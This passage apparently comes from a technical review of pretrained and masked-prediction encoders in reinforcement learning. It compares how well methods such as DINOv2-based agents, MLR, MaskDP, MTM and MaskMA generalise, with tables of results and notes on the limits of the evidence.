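Generalisation was a different story. With new objects and positions alone, the encoder trained from scratch still did best, as it had for Schneider and colleagues. But it failed when the surroundings changed too:

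| Drop in return from training conditions | From scratch | Best version of DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| New objects and a new table surface | 106% | 28% (last quarter fine-tuned) |
| Driving in moderately worse weather | 79% | 6% (frozen) |
| Driving in fog or storms at night | 87% | 33% (frozen) |

A drop of more than 100% means the agent did worse than random actions. Picking the best version after the test somewhat inflates DINOv2's results, but not nearly enough to explain the gaps. Fully fine-tuned encoders also failed under the most severe changes. They had lost most of their ability to classify ordinary photographs, and across all versions this ability correlated strongly with performance in the hardest scenes (0.92 in driving and 0.86 on the table-top task).

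Fine-tuned DINOv2 agents may also reach a higher final level of performance on the driving task. Their curves were nearly identical to the baseline's for the first 50,000 steps, then pulled ahead and stayed there. MLR's lead, by contrast, was largest early on. But the driving experiment ended at 400,000 steps, with only three runs, and DINOv2 has about four times as many parameters as the baseline's encoder, so its size could explain the lead.

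Jones and colleagues describe the benefits of pretrained encoders as consistent in imitation learning and in reinforcement learning without a world model. Their table of 14 earlier studies leaves out Hansen and colleagues, whose results contradict this. Hansen and colleagues trained their most robust agents from scratch with strong augmentation, and Jones and colleagues didn't test such an agent. In unfamiliar surroundings, pretraining clearly helps a world model trained without strong augmentation, but it is still unclear whether pretraining helps more than augmentation would.

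### Four kinds of generalisation

"Generalisation" covers several different changes, and success with one says little about the others.

The simplest is a change in appearance. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, define it as a set of environments that share the same states and the same transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ but produce different observations. A policy that recovered the state perfectly would not need to change at all. Most of the evidence above is of this kind, as are the results for drones in unfamiliar scenes. Pretraining isn't the only approach. Wang and colleagues use an auxiliary loss that splits each image's encoding into content $\mu$ and style $\epsilon$. They take $\mu'$ from an altered copy of the image, $\epsilon$ from the original, and train a decoder $d$ to rebuild the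 original's encoding $z$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = \lVert z - d(\mu', \epsilon) \rVert^2 .$$

If the content vector contained traces of the altered colours, they would conflict with the original style and increase the error. Another loss trains the content vector to predict the next state's content vector, so that it keeps what matters for control. The policy receives only the content vector.

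When the dynamics change, $T$ changes, so the same action has a different effect and recognising the scene is no longer enough. The evidence on such changes is thin and comes mostly from robots. For example, M3L was tested with heavier objects and MSDP with external pushes, but only the M3L tests included a baseline.

A new task changes the goal or the reward. Kim and colleagues' new games do this, but they also change the images and the rules, so a low score can't be attributed to any one change. Smaller changes may barely test generalisation. When Kim and colleagues switched 21 familiar games to a different mode, the methods' relative performance was much the same as on the original games. MaskDP's new goals were a similarly mild test. In Kim and colleagues' Atari experiments, the agents had some training on the new game, so the results measure how useful the encoder was for learning, not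 zero-shot transfer.

In multi-agent tasks, a policy may also have to generalise to new team sizes and new partners. MaskMA, HiSSD and MA2RL all transferred to new team sizes to some degree, but with familiar unit types and against the same built-in opponent.

In the main tests of every team method in the table below, each agent played with teammates from the same training process. A good win rate on an unseen map therefore doesn't show that an agent could work with teammates trained separately.

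### The methods side by side

In the table, "flat" indicates whether training continued until performance stopped improving. The budgets are not directly comparable because some count recorded steps and others count new experience.

MA-FPPO comes closest to testing final performance, but only MTM reports a pretrained agent clearly passing its baseline's plateau, and that was on one walking task. MaskMA tests generalisation far more broadly than the others, but it has no reward-driven phase, so it can't show what pretraining adds to reinforcement learning.

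| Method | Role of the objective | Target | Budget | Flat? | Generalisation tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-CURL | Auxiliary loss | Matching latent vector of a masked time step | 100,000–500,000 steps | Not shown | None | Beat CURL on 14 of 16 control tasks |
| MLR | Auxiliary loss | Latent vectors of complete images | 100,000–500,000 steps | No on the two harder tasks | None | Lead shrank from 156 to 40 points |
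| MaskDP | Pretraining | Raw states and actions | 4 million recorded steps per task | Final level similar to other methods in offline RL | New goals, same bodies | Closer to the goal than its baselines on most tasks |
| RePreM | Pretraining, then frozen | Matching latent vector of a masked state or action | Up to 10 million recorded steps per game, then 100,000 new ones | No | Two new Atari games | Modest lead over SGI with equal data |
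| MTM | Pretraining | Raw states, actions and usually returns | Fixed recordings | Baseline flat on one walking task | None beyond new uses of the model | Passed that baseline's plateau; little lead elsewhere |
| MSDP | Pretraining, then frozen | Current or next sensor readings | 30,000 samples, then 500,000 steps in simulation | On some tasks | Appearance and dynamics | Faster on two simulated tasks; 80–100% success under changed conditions |
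| MA2CL | Auxiliary loss | Matching latent vector of a masked agent | 1–20 million steps | Not established | None | Ahead of MAPPO on all 12 StarCraft maps |
| MaskMA | Pretraining only | Expert actions | 190,000 recorded battles | No online phase | Team size, on 60 unseen maps | 77.8% of battles won, against 43.7% for MADT |
| MA2E | Pretraining, then continued training | Raw observations and actions of teammates | 2 million steps in the main tests | Not on the hardest maps | None; random starts in training and testing | About 40% fewer steps on two maps, little time saved |
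| MA2RL | Auxiliary loss | Latent full state, plus entity features | Online training on one source task before transfer | Final levels close in multi-map training | Team size | 14 points above DT2GS on StarCraft transfers; at most about 3% in Spread |
| MA-JEPA | World model | Embeddings of the next observations | 100,000–400,000 steps | No | None | Far ahead of model-free methods, about level with DMAWM |
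| MA-FPPO | Pretraining, then online RL | Recorded actions, with guidance from rewards | 1 million updates, then 15–100 million steps | Near the maximum in StarCraft; no on HalfCheetah | None | Returns 29.8% above learning from scratch, 2–13% above imitation pretraining |
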